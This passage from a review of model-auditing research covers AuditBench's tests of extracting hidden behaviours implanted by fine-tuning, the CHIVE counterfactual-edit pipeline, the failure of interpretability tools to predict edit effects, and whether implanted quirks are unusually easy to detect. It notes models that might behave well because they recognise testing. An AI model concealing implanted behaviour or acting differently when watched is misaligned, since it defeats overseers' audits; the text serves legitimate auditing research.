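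The results also depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. They tuned some models on documents that describe the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrate it. Among models that were easier to get a confession from, internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9% for the document-trained ones and from 33.5 to 34.4% for the conversation-trained ones. Among models that were harder to get a confession from, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above that of ordinary chat.

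Raw text continuation worked especially well on document-trained models, with success rates above 80%. These models had learned the behaviour from running text, so when they continue such text, they probably reproduce parts of the training documents. An auditor shouldn't expect the same success with a model tuned on conversations.

AuditBench is weaker evidence about model diffing. Its five internal tools examined only the adapted model, so their poor results don't show that methods comparing it with the original would fail. The agent was also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that the gap between having a tool and using it well may narrow with more capable agents.

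### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

An auditor who has found a strange behaviour still needs to explain it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Their method extends the counterfactual edit from classifiers to open text. Open text has no label probability to measure, so they sample many answers and count how often the behaviour occurs.

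They developed a pipeline called CHIVE that finds and tests such behaviours automatically:

1. Collect 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a language model flag unexpected behaviour in the answers.
3. Have an agent make 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, collecting new answers each time.
4. Have another model judge whether the results support the agent's explanation.

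In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, stating that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only 1 of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the names more than on the arithmetic, a shortcut much like those in classifiers. Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2.

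Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools for interpreting a model's internal state: a sparse autoencoder and two kinds of model trained to describe internal states in words. A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour. It estimated the probability that the claim was true, either without a tool or with up to five uses of one. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

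None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the true claims had a description that explicitly stated the cause.

The researchers allowed the tools only to read the internal state, because changing it would come close to running the experiment. They also kept only behaviours with a clear, reproducible cause. For these behaviours, an auditor who can edit the prompt should do that instead of using the tools. But the tools' failure is a reason to doubt them on questions that editing the prompt can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.

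They also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own answers. The models improved, even on new kinds of prompts, and roughly matched Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted these effects just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. An auditor should treat a model's explanation of its own behavior as another hypothesis to test.

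CHIVE doesn't show whether adaptation caused a behaviour. To find out, an auditor can run the same edits on the original model and on a placebo model. If renaming the inputs has the same effect on all three models, the shortcut existed before adaptation.

### Whether implanted behaviours are too easy to find

Nearly all the successes of model diffing come from models in which researchers had implanted a behaviour. The objection to this evidence is that implanted behaviours are unnaturally easy to find, so the tools will perform worse on ordinary models than these results suggest.

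Minder and colleagues make this argument about their own results. Their trace nearly vanished once the tuning data became varied, and they found little or none after general chat tuning. Karvonen and colleagues add an explanation of why the tools work on implanted behaviours. Narrow tuning puts a concept unrelated to the prompt into the model's internal state, such as cats during a question about physics, so an auditor can find it by looking for whatever doesn't belong. In the Gemma example, the cause was the word "max", which did belong in the prompt, so nothing looked out of place.

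These studies also set different tasks, which makes the contrast between them less clear. Earlier tests had an auditor discover an unknown behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues told the predictor the behaviour and had it judge possible causes. The tools might also fail at judging causes for implanted behaviours. Supporters could argue that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting explanations nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where the tools were used this way, and report that Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone.

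Some evidence points the other way. Kocher and colleagues' method still found the subject when two thirds of the training documents were ordinary text. They also applied it to a Llama model that its developers had tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, with no deliberately hidden behaviour. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which fit that training, though anyone could notice this style by reading a few answers. Tulu-3's odd sentence also came from its developers' ordinary tuning data, not from an implanted behaviour, and Jiang and colleagues found it by searching that data. Implanted behaviours can also be hard to find, as shown by the 22.2% success rate on AuditBench's hardest models.

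How much the objection matters depends on the adaptation. A company that tunes a model on thousands of similar customer-service conversations is doing narrow fine-tuning, so the tests on implanted behaviours may be fairly realistic for its case. Even then, the tools are likely to reveal what all the examples have in common, which the company already knows. A fault that comes from a small part of the data is harder to detect. For a general chat model, there is better evidence so far for searching the tuning data and editing prompts than for comparing internal states.

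An auditor can also measure the difficulty directly by planting a harmless quirk. They would add examples of the quirk to the real tuning data, perhaps 1% of the total, and tune a copy of the model on the mixture. Someone who doesn't know the quirk would then look for it with the chosen tool. Keeping the share near 1% leaves the rest of the data as varied as the data used to tune the real model, and such variety weakened the trace in Minder and colleagues' experiments.
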